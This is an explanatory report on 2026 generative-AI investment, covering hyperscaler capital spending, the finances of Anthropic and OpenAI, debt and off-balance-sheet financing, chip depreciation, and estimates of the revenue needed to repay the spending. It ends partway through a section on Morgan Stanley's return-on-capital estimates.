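# Investment in Generative AI and Its Expected Returns: The Economic and Social Reasons for the Spending

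## Who is spending, how much, and where the money comes from

Generative AI is software, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, that produces text, images, computer code and other material on request. Developers train these systems on enormous amounts of data, and both training them and answering users require data centers full of specialized chips. Chips, buildings and electricity make generative AI far more expensive to supply than most software, and the companies behind it are paying for them well before the income arrives.

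Two groups of companies matter most here. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models. Hyperscalers run the largest cloud data centers, and most of them rent computing power to other businesses. The term usually refers to Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Alphabet belongs to both groups.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a quarterly tally of company results. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion of revenue in the same quarter. The comparison is crude, since the four hyperscalers also have AI income and a data center earns money for years, but it gives a fair idea of how far spending has outpaced revenue.

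### Capital expenditure since 2022

Capital expenditure (capex) is money a company spends on assets that last more than a year. For the five companies below, that mainly means chips, data centers and power equipment. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, took the yearly figures from the companies' regulatory filings and earnings calls. The last column shows forecasts that Fitzgerald collected at the end of October 2026. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

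| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast as of June | 2026, forecast as of October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | – |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 720–740 (four companies) |

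The rows are not perfectly comparable. Microsoft's figures up to 2025 cover fiscal years that end in June, while its October forecast covers calendar 2026, so the jump from $65 billion to $170 billion spans eighteen months rather than twelve. Oracle's fiscal year ends in May. Meta and Microsoft count some lease payments that the others leave out. Wachter and Wachter judge these differences small next to the growth in the totals, which seems right, since the totals have roughly quintupled in four years.

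A bigger problem is that the totals include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and delivery network, offices, and ordinary cloud storage. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending, leaving over $27 billion for everything else. None of the five companies reports an AI-only figure in these totals. A rough estimate of the AI portion is the increase over 2022 spending, which is about $226 billion for 2025 and $600 billion for 2026 on the June forecast. This method counts any growth in the companies' ordinary business as AI spending and omits whatever they were already spending on AI in 2022.

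Companies other than these five are also building. Wachter and Wachter put the 2025 capex of Elon Musk's xAI and four "neoclouds" (smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) at about $38 billion, which is not included in the table.

Spending at this rate has used up most of the hyperscalers' spare cash. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations that remains after capital expenditure and can go to dividends, share purchases, acquisitions or debt repayment. Fitzgerald found that the four largest spenders' combined free cash flow fell to $62 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter alone, it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion, partly because of a European Commission fine and a large inventory bill. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over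 a year, as Chittum reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026).

The companies attribute the spending to demand they cannot yet meet. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply." The company trimmed its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Amazon and Alphabet have both told investors to expect spending to rise significantly in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four will likely spend a trillion dollars that year, and Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five will spend $1.09 trillion. As of June, none of the five had issued formal guidance for 2027.

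Companies have already contracted for some of their future spending through purchase commitments, which oblige them to buy computing capacity, equipment or energy in later years. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion in purchase commitments, more than four times its 2026 capex forecast, plus $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. A company with commitments this large cannot simply stop spending if demand is lower than expected, although the payments are spread over many years.

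### Following one dollar

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to trace of any developer's, because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Roughly 80% of its revenue in the first half of that year came from companies that pay by usage, and the rest came from individual subscriptions and other sources, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026).

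Anthropic spent about 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure, Parekh (2026) calculates in *AI*. Fifteen months earlier, it had spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue. A little over 8 cents remained as operating profit, and the other 44 or so paid for staff, sales and the rest of the business. Over the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion, around 15 cents per dollar of revenue, on answering paying customers. It spent several times that on computing for research and future models, so customers' payments went more toward developing new models than running current ones.

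Money spent on computing goes to cloud companies, chiefly Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which own the data centers and chips. Some of that money also reaches AI developers through these companies. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces the three run (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026).

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates what a cloud company pays for a typical AI campus drawing 200 megawatts, about as much power as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes use. The building costs about $2.2 billion, at $11 million per megawatt. Substations, transmission lines and grid connections add $0.4 billion. The computing equipment costs $5.6 billion, assuming that AI chips take up 70% of the capacity and cost $40 million per megawatt. Chips, servers and networking therefore make up about 68% of the total, the building 27%, and the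 power supply 5%. Alphabet's actual spending in the third quarter was split similarly, with 65% going to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centers.

The cloud company buys the chips and constructs the building first, then recovers the cost from developers over several years. The developer signs for capacity before it knows how many customers it will have. Each company in the chain therefore risks not earning enough from its customers to cover what it has committed to spend.

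Anthropic has committed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for computing capacity whether or not it uses it, though payment falls due only as the clouds deliver, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote in a draft of its prospectus, which Dina quoted in *We must pay Google the difference* (2026). Many of Anthropic's own contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and as of June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to deliver. It has been trying to narrow the gap by offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums.

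The first loss therefore falls on Anthropic's shareholders. If Anthropic ran out of money, the loss would pass to the cloud companies, which would own chips and buildings without the tenant they had planned for. They could look for another tenant, but a slump that bankrupted one large developer would probably have hurt the others too. The chip makers and construction firms would keep the money they had already received but lose future orders. Broadcom, a chip designer, is an exception. Anthropic has about $161 billion of equipment leases tied to Broadcom, which has sought $60 billion of debt to fund the chips. Broadcom and its lenders could therefore lose money if Anthropic, which is the customer of Broadcom's customer, cannot pay. Suppliers also sometimes invest in the developers that buy from them, an arrangement called circular financing, and could then lose both their investment and future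 orders.

### The accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI is a private company, and its figures reach the public through investors and the press. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. An operating loss is what a company loses on its ordinary business, before interest, taxes and changes in the value of its financing. "Adjusted" means that the company has left out some costs. The largest known omission is stock pay, which came to $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which draws on The Wall Street Journal. With stock pay included, the loss would be about $13.5 billion.

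Neither number equals the cash that left the company, because stock pay uses no cash and bills may be due in a different quarter from the one in which they are recorded. OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 the quarter before. New investment covers the shortfall. In November, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off any stock market listing until 2027.

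In its October prospectus, Anthropic reported first-half revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion, most of which involved no cash. Convertible notes and similar instruments accounted for $72.4 billion of the loss. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of the shares it would have to hand over, and accounting rules required it to book the increase as a loss. The operating loss for the half was $693 million, but operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash. After $482 million of spending on property and equipment, free cash flow was about $3.4 billion.

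| Anthropic | Revenue | Operating result | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | $4.6 billion | –$8.06 billion | $42 billion, about $34 billion of it an accounting charge |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | –$693 million | $80.7 billion, $72.4 billion of it an accounting charge |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | –$567 million | $23.3 billion, most of it an accounting charge |

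Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second, its first of the period, according to an amendment it filed on November 2 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The loss came mainly from two expenses. The company spent $5.0 billion on computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity reserved years ahead, and it booked $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Revenue grew 47% from the previous quarter, after growing 144% the quarter before that, and price cuts and discounts reduced it by about $600 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

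Anthropic's $17 billion and OpenAI's $10 billion are not directly comparable because the two companies count revenue differently. When a cloud partner sells access to Claude, Anthropic records the full sale as revenue, while OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Counting the full sale raises revenue and costs by the same amount and leaves the profit or loss in dollars unchanged, so the companies' losses are easier to compare than their sales.

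Comparison is harder still with run-rate revenue, which AI companies often quote. Run-rate revenue is the latest month's or quarter's revenue multiplied up to a full year, so it matches a year's actual revenue only if customers keep buying at the same pace. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives about $68 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI's own figure as of the end of September was about $50 billion, probably because it was calculated from the latest month, which gives a higher result when sales are rising. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given investors a figure $20 billion higher only a month before it reported the $50 billion in October, and that observers took the gap as an admission that AI companies' business models were weaker than their leaders had claimed.

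Anthropic's commitments far exceed its income on any of these measures. The November amendment put purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, or some thirteen times its third-quarter run rate. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it has raised more since. It priced its shares at $83 each on November 18, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, and the share price briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion the next day, according to CBS News's *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed that day at just over $97, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

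### From cash to debt

For most of their history the large technology companies paid for investment out of their own profits and carried much less debt than other firms. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, an institution that central banks own), argue that AI investment has become too large for profits alone to cover. They expected companies to turn to debt rather than new stock, because AI share prices were volatile and new shares dilute existing owners. The record share sales by SpaceX and Anthropic later in 2026 suggest that they underestimated how much developers could raise by selling stock. Unlike stock, debt lets the hyperscalers spread the cost of a building over the years in which it earns money.

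The hyperscalers first borrowed through ordinary bonds. They sold over $100 billion of them in 2025, mostly with maturities of more than five years, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Over the same period, the price of insurance against the companies' default rose, most for those with lower credit ratings.

A second source is private credit, meaning loans that specialized investment funds negotiate directly with a borrower and usually hold until repayment. These funds accept risks that banks and bond buyers often avoid, such as a half-built site with one tenant and no certain power supply. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that outstanding private loans to AI-related companies, including "big data" and cloud companies, grew from almost nothing to over $200 billion and could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. They also found that private lenders charge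 AI companies an interest margin of 6.2 percentage points, against 6.1 for other borrowers. Lenders seem to regard AI as an average risk, while stock prices imply exceptional profits. They conclude that either the lenders are underestimating the risk or the stock market is overestimating the future income.

The most complex method is the separate project company. A hyperscaler and outside investors set up a company to own a data center. The company borrows most of the cost and services the debt with the hyperscaler's lease payments. Van Nieuwerburgh describes the largest example, Meta's Hyperion project, a campus of about two gigawatts that will cost around $30 billion. Meta sold 80% of the equity to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion, and the joint venture borrowed $27 billion in October 2025. Debt covers about 90% of the project's cost, whereas debt stood at 25% on Meta's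 own books.

Meta has agreed to five four-year leases, running from 2029 to 2049, and may leave at the end of any of them. If it leaves, the owners sell the property, and Meta must pay the difference if the sale brings in less than a guaranteed minimum. Lenders can therefore expect repayment whether Meta stays or leaves, as long as Meta can pay. Neither the future rent nor the guarantee appears on Meta's balance sheet for now, even though one of the two will certainly fall due. The debt pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds, and Van Nieuwerburgh puts the extra cost at over $5 billion. He argues that Meta accepts this cost because investors value the company like a software business, and tens of billions of dollars in visible debt would put that valuation at risk.

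BIS economists call such arrangements "shadow borrowing." Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Moody's estimate that hyperscalers have about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion is not on their balance sheets. He also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that hyperscalers will need $2.9 trillion for additional computing between 2025 and 2028, and that outside investors will supply more than half of it. Frontier developers also depend on this credit. When he wrote in March 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public credit rating, and they obtained data centers largely because lenders trusted the hyperscalers acting as intermediaries. If AI income falls short, part of the loss will fall on the insurers and private credit funds that hold the debt and the banks that lend to the project companies.

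## How much the spending has to earn

Chips, buildings and power equipment bring in money for a limited number of years, so they are worth buying only if that income repays their cost and leaves investors a return. Optimists and pessimists about AI calculate the income needed in the same way, with the arithmetic banks use to set mortgage payments. They disagree about the inputs, most of all about how many years the chips will last.

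### Repaying one year's spending

Suppose a company spends an amount C now and wants a return of r a year. A dollar that arrives a year from now is worth only 1/(1 + r) dollars today, because a dollar in hand could have been earning r in the meantime. A dollar that arrives in two years is worth 1/(1 + r)², and so on. If the investment brings in the same sum every year for n years, the company reaches its target when those sums, each discounted in this way, add up to C. Solving for the yearly sum gives:

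yearly sum = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

An asset that lasted one year would have to bring in its whole cost, C, plus a return of C × r. One that lasted forever would have to bring in only C × r a year, since its owner would never need to replace it.

The four largest spenders forecast a total of about $730 billion in spending for 2026. Suppose that all of it goes to AI, which is an overestimate, and that 65% goes to equipment and 35% to buildings, as in Alphabet's third-quarter spending. Suppose also that investors want a return of 10% a year and that the buildings last 20 years. The buildings then cost $255.5 billion and must bring in about $30 billion a year. The equipment costs $474.5 billion and must bring in $109 billion a year if it lasts six years, or $191 billion if it lasts three. Halving the equipment's life less than doubles the yearly sum because investors who get their money back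 sooner need less compensation for waiting.

These sums have to be left over after the owner has paid for electricity, repairs and staff. Dividing them by the margin, the share of revenue that remains after such running costs, gives the required revenue, which is the yearly revenue an investment must bring in to repay its cost with a stated return. The margin should be calculated before depreciation, the yearly charge in the accounts for equipment losing its value, because the formula already covers the cost of the equipment and would otherwise count it twice.

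A cloud company has a much higher margin than a developer. Goldman Sachs analysts estimated in September 2026 that running a data center costs about $836 million a year per gigawatt of capacity, according to 张, in *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？*. That is about 7% of the revenue they think each gigawatt needs, so a company that only rents out computing would keep about 93 cents of each dollar. Anthropic spends about 48 cents of each customer dollar on computing, which leaves about 45 cents after running costs to repay the data center's owner.

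| Equipment lasts | Needed after running costs, per year | Cloud companies' required revenue | Developers' required revenue, if they rent all the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | $139 billion | $149 billion | $311 billion |
| Four years | $180 billion | $193 billion | $403 billion |
| Three years | $221 billion | $237 billion | $495 billion |

At their third-quarter pace, OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $108 billion a year, roughly a third of the lowest figure in the last column. This comparison makes the shortfall look too large, because developers do not use all the capacity. Meta, for example, buys chips largely for its own services, and the return on them appears as higher advertising sales, which nobody reports as AI revenue. But the table also understates what the spending has to earn, because a half-built data center earns nothing. If income starts a year late, the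 cost grows by 10% in the meantime, which raises every figure in the table.

The amount the companies need to earn rises with each year of spending. If they spent $730 billion every year on equipment that lasted six years, they would need $139 billion a year to repay the first year's purchases, $278 billion to repay two years' worth and $834 billion to repay six. After that, they would retire the oldest equipment as they bought new, and only the buildings would keep adding to the total. If the equipment lasted three years, the total would rise faster at first, reaching $662 billion after three years instead of $417 billion, but by the sixth year it would be lower, at about $752 billion instead of $834 billion. However, the same spending would keep only half as much equipment running.

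Spending has not been level. Forecasters expect about $1.1 trillion in 2027, and that year's spending alone would add $209 billion a year to the $139 billion, even if the equipment lasts six years. LPL's *Beyond the Numbers* (2026), a research note from an American brokerage, concludes that the outcome depends less on whether demand for AI exists than on whether revenue can grow faster than the companies' stock of assets.

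### How long the chips last

An asset's useful life is the number of years it earns money, or the number the accounts assume it will. Depreciation on $474.5 billion of equipment is $79 billion a year over six years, or $158 billion a year over three. The company has already spent the cash either way, but a longer life in the accounts raises its reported profit in the early years, and shareholders pay close attention to reported profit.

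The large technology companies have mostly lengthened the periods over which they depreciate servers. According to *Depreciation* (DSHR, 2025), a blog post that draws on an article in The Economist, Microsoft went from four years to six in 2022, and Alphabet followed in 2023. Amazon and Oracle moved from five years to six in 2024, and Meta from five to five and a half in January 2025. Amazon then returned to five years for some of its equipment, which it expected to reduce its 2025 operating profit by $700 million, or about 1%. Its five-year period is the shortest of any cloud provider's, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm.

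Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that assuming such long lives inflates profits. He estimated that the large technology companies would understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. In July 2025, Jim Chanos, who also bets on falling share prices, had argued that if Meta's AI chips really last two or three years, most of its profits are "materially overstated."

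The Economist estimated that depreciating servers over three years would take $780 billion off the combined market value of five large companies, and that depreciating them over two years would take off $1.6 trillion. It multiplied the lost profit by the companies' current ratio of market value to profit, so the estimates hold only if investors have not already allowed for shorter server lives. Analysts at Barclays estimated a more modest reduction of 5% to 10% in earnings per share at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta.

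How much the data centers have to earn depends on how long their chips actually keep earning. Accounts that assume too long a life do not change that amount, but they do mislead investors about profits. Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, estimated in 2025 that the chips keep earning for one to three years. His *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives an example based on Microsoft's AI spending of roughly $80 billion a year. If half of that bought hardware that lasted three years, replacing it would cost about $13 billion a year, while six-year accounting would show a cost of only $6.5 billion.

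His evidence for physical wear is thin. It comes from one unnamed Google engineer, who said that AI chips running at 60% to 70% of capacity last one to two years, and three at most. The argument that chips become obsolete is better. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, releases a new generation about once a year, and its Blackwell chips answer users' requests four to five times as fast as the H100 chips of two years earlier, which belong to the Hopper generation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked in 2025 that once Blackwell was shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away."

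The companies reply that a chip does not stop earning when a faster one appears. Training the newest models requires the best chips available, but answering routine questions or summarizing documents does not, so a cloud company can move older chips to simpler, cheaper work. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2025 that chips the company had shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilization. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, and a busy chip may earn much less than it did when new.

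DSHR sensibly suggests retiring a chip when its income no longer covers its electricity. Where power is scarce, the owner may do better to scrap it before then, because a newer chip could do several times as much work with the same electricity.

Rental prices are the best evidence on this, though they do not settle it. Nvidia's B200 Blackwell chip cost around $50,000 when it came out in late 2024. It rented for about $3.20 an hour in early 2025, and some months later the lowest price was $2.80. An owner who rents it out 70% of the time must charge $3.28 an hour to recover the purchase price with a 10% return if the chip lasts three years, or $2.15 if it lasts five, before paying for electricity or the building. At $2.80, the chip earns that return over five years but not over three.

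Most of the price drop in 2025 came from small new rental firms undercutting one another, while prices at the hyperscalers hardly moved. In 2026 computing became scarce. 张 reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google raised cloud prices for several kinds of work. Goldman's analysts wrote that computing was selling for well above the long-run price they assume, according to 金融界. Anthropic's costly short-notice rentals in the third quarter are consistent with this scarcity.

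A shortage keeps old chips in use because customers who can't get new ones will accept older ones, but the shortage may not last. Goldman expects the industry to add about 20 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, 35 in 2027 and 57 in 2028. In 2029, chips bought in 2026 will be three years old, and their owners will have to find customers for them while all of that newer equipment is also available.

In mid-2026 Amazon told investors that its servers and networking equipment break even after about three years and last five to six. By that account, all the profit comes from the later years that Burry and Kshirsagar doubt. If income stays level, equipment that breaks even in three years returns about 24% a year if it lasts six years, 20% if it lasts five, 13% if it lasts four and 0% if it lasts only three. Rents that fall as the chips age would lower all of these returns except the 0%.

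The useful life of chips also affects how much the companies must spend, because chips that wear out sooner need replacing sooner. Goldman Sachs lists useful life among the most critical assumptions behind its estimate that the world will invest about $7.6 trillion in AI computing, data centers and power between 2026 and 2031.

### Three well-known estimates

The best-known estimates of required revenue come from the consulting firm Bain & Company and the banks J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs. They range from $300 billion to $2 trillion a year, mostly because the firms were answering different questions.

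| Estimate | Spending to repay | Return | Required revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bain, September 2025 | About $500 billion a year by 2030, worldwide | None stated | $2 trillion a year by 2030 |
| J.P. Morgan, November 2025 | AI investment through 2030 | 10% | $650 billion a year, indefinitely |
| Goldman Sachs, September 2026 | $1.73 trillion, six companies, 2026 and 2027 | 15% | About $473 billion a year, 2028 to 2030 |
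| Goldman Sachs, September 2026 | The same | Zero | About $300 billion a year |

Bain estimated that building enough computing capacity to meet the demand it expected in 2030 would cost about $500 billion a year. If cloud companies kept to their past ratio of investment to revenue, supporting that spending would take $2 trillion in revenue, or four dollars for every dollar of capital expenditure. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* points out that Bain expected AI to bring in only $1.2 trillion even with the fastest adoption it considered, which leaves the often-quoted shortfall of $800 billion.

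*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft paper that makes the same case as Kshirsagar's post, puts the shortfall at over $1.5 trillion if chips last one to three years. That raises Bain's required revenue by about a third.

Bain's figure is much higher than the one the repayment formula gives. Under the formula, cloud companies that spend $500 billion a year on equipment that lasts six years would need to earn about $614 billion a year after six years. Bain's figure is higher because its ratio reflects everything a cloud company does, including its software, research, sales staff and ordinary profits, while the formula covers only the data centers. If the computing reached customers through developers with Anthropic's costs, the formula would require about $1.3 trillion a year, which closes roughly half the gap. The rest of the gap depends on whether AI services will need as much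 revenue per dollar of investment as older cloud services did. They may well need less, since chips are a much larger part of their cost, so Bain's ratio is probably too high. Its spending forecast, however, has turned out too low, since four companies alone will exceed it in 2026.

J.P. Morgan did use a target return, so its estimate is closer to the worked example. The estimate covers investment through 2030 and assumes the revenue continues indefinitely. At a 10% return, $650 billion a year forever could repay at most $6.5 trillion, and only with no spending on electricity or replacement chips. Under the worked example's assumptions, that revenue would support about $3.2 trillion of data centers if the equipment lasts six years, or $2 trillion if it lasts three. Goldman now expects six companies to spend $5.9 trillion between 2026 and 2030. Repaying that would take about $1.2 trillion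 of cloud revenue a year with equipment that lasts six years, so J.P. Morgan's figure is probably now too low for a 10% return.

Spending forecasts have been rising so fast that any estimate of how much the spending has to earn is out of date within months. In January 2026, a Goldman team led by Ben Snider told clients that growth in AI capital expenditure would start to slow and that the profit needed to justify it would not appear, according to Fortune (2026). By September, analysts' average forecast for five companies' spending in 2026 and 2027 had risen about 66%, from $1.14 trillion to $1.89 trillion.

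Goldman's September analysis, by a team under Eric Sheridan, is the most explicit of the three. It covers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, and 赵's *高盛测算* gives its inputs. Of the $1.73 trillion the six will spend in 2026 and 2027, about $1.21 trillion is for computing equipment with a five-year life and $518 billion is for land and buildings with a 15-year life. Depreciation comes to about $276 billion a year. A 15% return requires $129.5 billion of profit after tax, or $164 billion before it. Running costs for about 41 gigawatts add about $34 billion. Together, depreciation, pre-tax profit and running costs come to around $474 billion a year. Goldman's own figure for the three years from 2028 to 2030 is $1.42 trillion.

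The 15% is easier to reach than it sounds, because Goldman measures it against the average of the two years' spending, $863 billion. That makes the required return $129.5 billion, which is only 7.5% of the full $1.73 trillion. The true return is higher than 7.5%, because the depreciation charge recovers part of the original spending each year. With Goldman's costs and equipment lives, and income that stays level for as long as the equipment works, the repayment formula gives a return of about 14% a year before tax.

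To break even, the six companies would need about $920 billion over the three years, or just over $300 billion a year. Breaking even here means covering running costs and wear on the equipment, with no return for shareholders or lenders. Ryan Hammond, another Goldman analyst, gave a similar estimate of about $300 billion of AI revenue a year in a separate note to clients, according to 界面's *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入才能覆盖巨额投资* (2026).

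If the equipment lasted three years instead of five, depreciation alone would rise by about $160 billion a year and the required revenue would pass $630 billion. Goldman also assumes that a gigawatt of capacity costs $42 billion to build, and Van Nieuwerburgh's figures for a typical campus imply about the same, $41 billion. But Nvidia expects about $40 billion of sales per gigawatt from its next generation of chips, Rubin, compared with $25 billion for Blackwell. If Nvidia is right, a given budget will buy fewer gigawatts than Goldman assumes, and each will have to earn more than the $11.6 billion a year that Goldman requires. Faster chips should make that easier, because each gigawatt will do more work.

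Goldman's calculation excludes leases, separate project companies such as the one behind Meta's Hyperion campus, and deals to use other firms' computing. 赵 puts AI commitments that do not appear on balance sheets at about $3 trillion. Goldman also leaves out the $4.14 trillion it expects the six companies to spend from 2028 to 2030. If that spending requires as much revenue per dollar as the spending of 2026 and 2027, it will require a further $3.4 trillion in revenue.

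Goldman argues that the target is within reach by comparing it with contracts that customers have already signed. In mid-2026, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet had about $1.69 trillion of cloud orders still to deliver, 152% more than a year earlier. Under Goldman's assumptions, the three need about $1 trillion of revenue from 2028 to 2030, equal to 59% of those orders. The share is 40% for Microsoft, 68% for Amazon and 78% for Alphabet.

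These orders are weaker support than the percentages suggest. They include work unrelated to AI, and the companies will deliver some of them before 2028 or after 2030. A large part also comes from a few AI developers, including Anthropic, which can pay only if investors keep funding them.

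## The case that the spending will pay

The companies building the data centers expect to make a good profit on them. When Amazon announced in February 2026 that it would invest about $200 billion that year, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, anticipated a "strong long-term return on invested capital" (quoted in Wachter and Wachter). People who share this view point to the sales that cloud companies have already made, estimates of what each new data center will earn, and the possibility that AI will one day do most of the economy's thinking work. Each of these arguments involves larger sums than the one before it and has less evidence to support it.

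### Sales and shortages

Google Cloud, Alphabet's cloud division, had revenue of $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 103% from a year earlier. Its operating profit roughly tripled, from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, according to Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. Microsoft reported quarterly revenue for its cloud platform, Azure, in dollars for the first time. Azure's revenue was $33.2 billion, up 48% (Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*), after growing 43% the quarter before. AI developers are growing faster still. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was almost four times its revenue for all of 2025.

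One year of revenue growth at Google Cloud nearly covers the annual revenue needed to justify Alphabet's 2026 spending, even if chips wear out quickly. The division's quarterly revenue rose by $15.5 billion over the year, or about $62 billion annualized. Alphabet expects to spend about $200 billion in 2026 across all its businesses. At a 10% return, with 65% of the money going to equipment, that spending requires about $41 billion of cloud revenue a year if the equipment lasts six years, or $65 billion if it lasts three, as pessimists expect.

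This comparison is generous to Alphabet. Part of the growth came from selling complete systems built around Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, which some customers now install in their own data centers. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, called these sales "a meaningful contributor." They bring in money only once, while renting out a chip brings in money for years. Cloud revenue also has to pay for engineers and sales staff. Operating profit is a safer guide because it accounts for those costs and for depreciation. It rose by $7.5 billion, or about $30 billion at an annual rate, which before tax is 15% of the $200 billion. But much of the equipment Alphabet bought in 2026 had barely begun to generate revenue.

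The capacity shortage is further evidence of demand. In a glut, chips would sit idle and prices would fall. Instead, Microsoft's engineers got more work out of existing chips and storage in the third quarter and gave the extra capacity to Foundry, its platform for selling access to AI models. Prices there for the better models were higher than the company had expected, according to 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026).

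Customers have also signed up for years ahead. Microsoft had $677 billion in contracted commercial orders still to deliver at the end of September, 73% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%* (2026). New orders in the quarter fell 12%, mostly because Microsoft had signed one very large Azure contract a year before.

But the shortage may end as new capacity opens, and some of the buyers are AI labs that depend on investors' money. Kurian named these labs first when he listed the sources of demand. Sales to ordinary businesses are better evidence that the spending will pay, and he said that companies already using Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for businesses, had more than quadrupled their spending in a year.

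Alphabet's shares nevertheless fell more than 11% after it published these results (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). The company had sold $84.8 billion of new shares in June to help fund its data centers, and its free cash flow was still negative. Luke Lango, an independent analyst, called this a "how do we pay for it" problem rather than a "nobody wants it" problem.

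The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects the funding problem to ease. It forecasts that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta's combined cash from operations will rise from $739 billion in 2026 to $1.23 trillion in 2028, while their new borrowing falls from $238 billion to $90 billion, according to 李's *科技巨头砸这么多钱，AI投资回报率到底行不行?*. But it expects them to spend $1.64 trillion on data centers in 2028, about $400 billion more than their operations bring in. The forecast borrowing would cover less than a quarter of that gap, so it presumably leaves out leases, share sales or some other source of money.

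### What a gigawatt of chips earns

In July 2026 three Morgan Stanley analysts, Brian Nowak, Stephen Byrd and Adam Wood, estimated the return on capital from new AI data centers (yearly after-tax operating profit as a share of the money invested). 卜 sets out their assumptions in *帐算的过来！大摩：推理时代，生成式AI资本回报率或达25-50%*. They considered a one-gigawatt data center with about 410,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a later version of Blackwell, and three ways of making money from it. A cloud company can rent out the chips. A developer can sell access to its models by the token (a piece of text a little shorter than a word), running them on chips it either owns or rents.

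| Business | Main assumptions | Yearly revenue | Yearly costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting out chips | $8.50 per chip per hour, 75% of hours rented | $22.9 billion | $7.6 billion | 31% return on capital |
| Selling models on owned chips | $1.75 per million tokens, 65% of computing serves customers | $30.4 billion | $7.6 billion | 46% return on capital |
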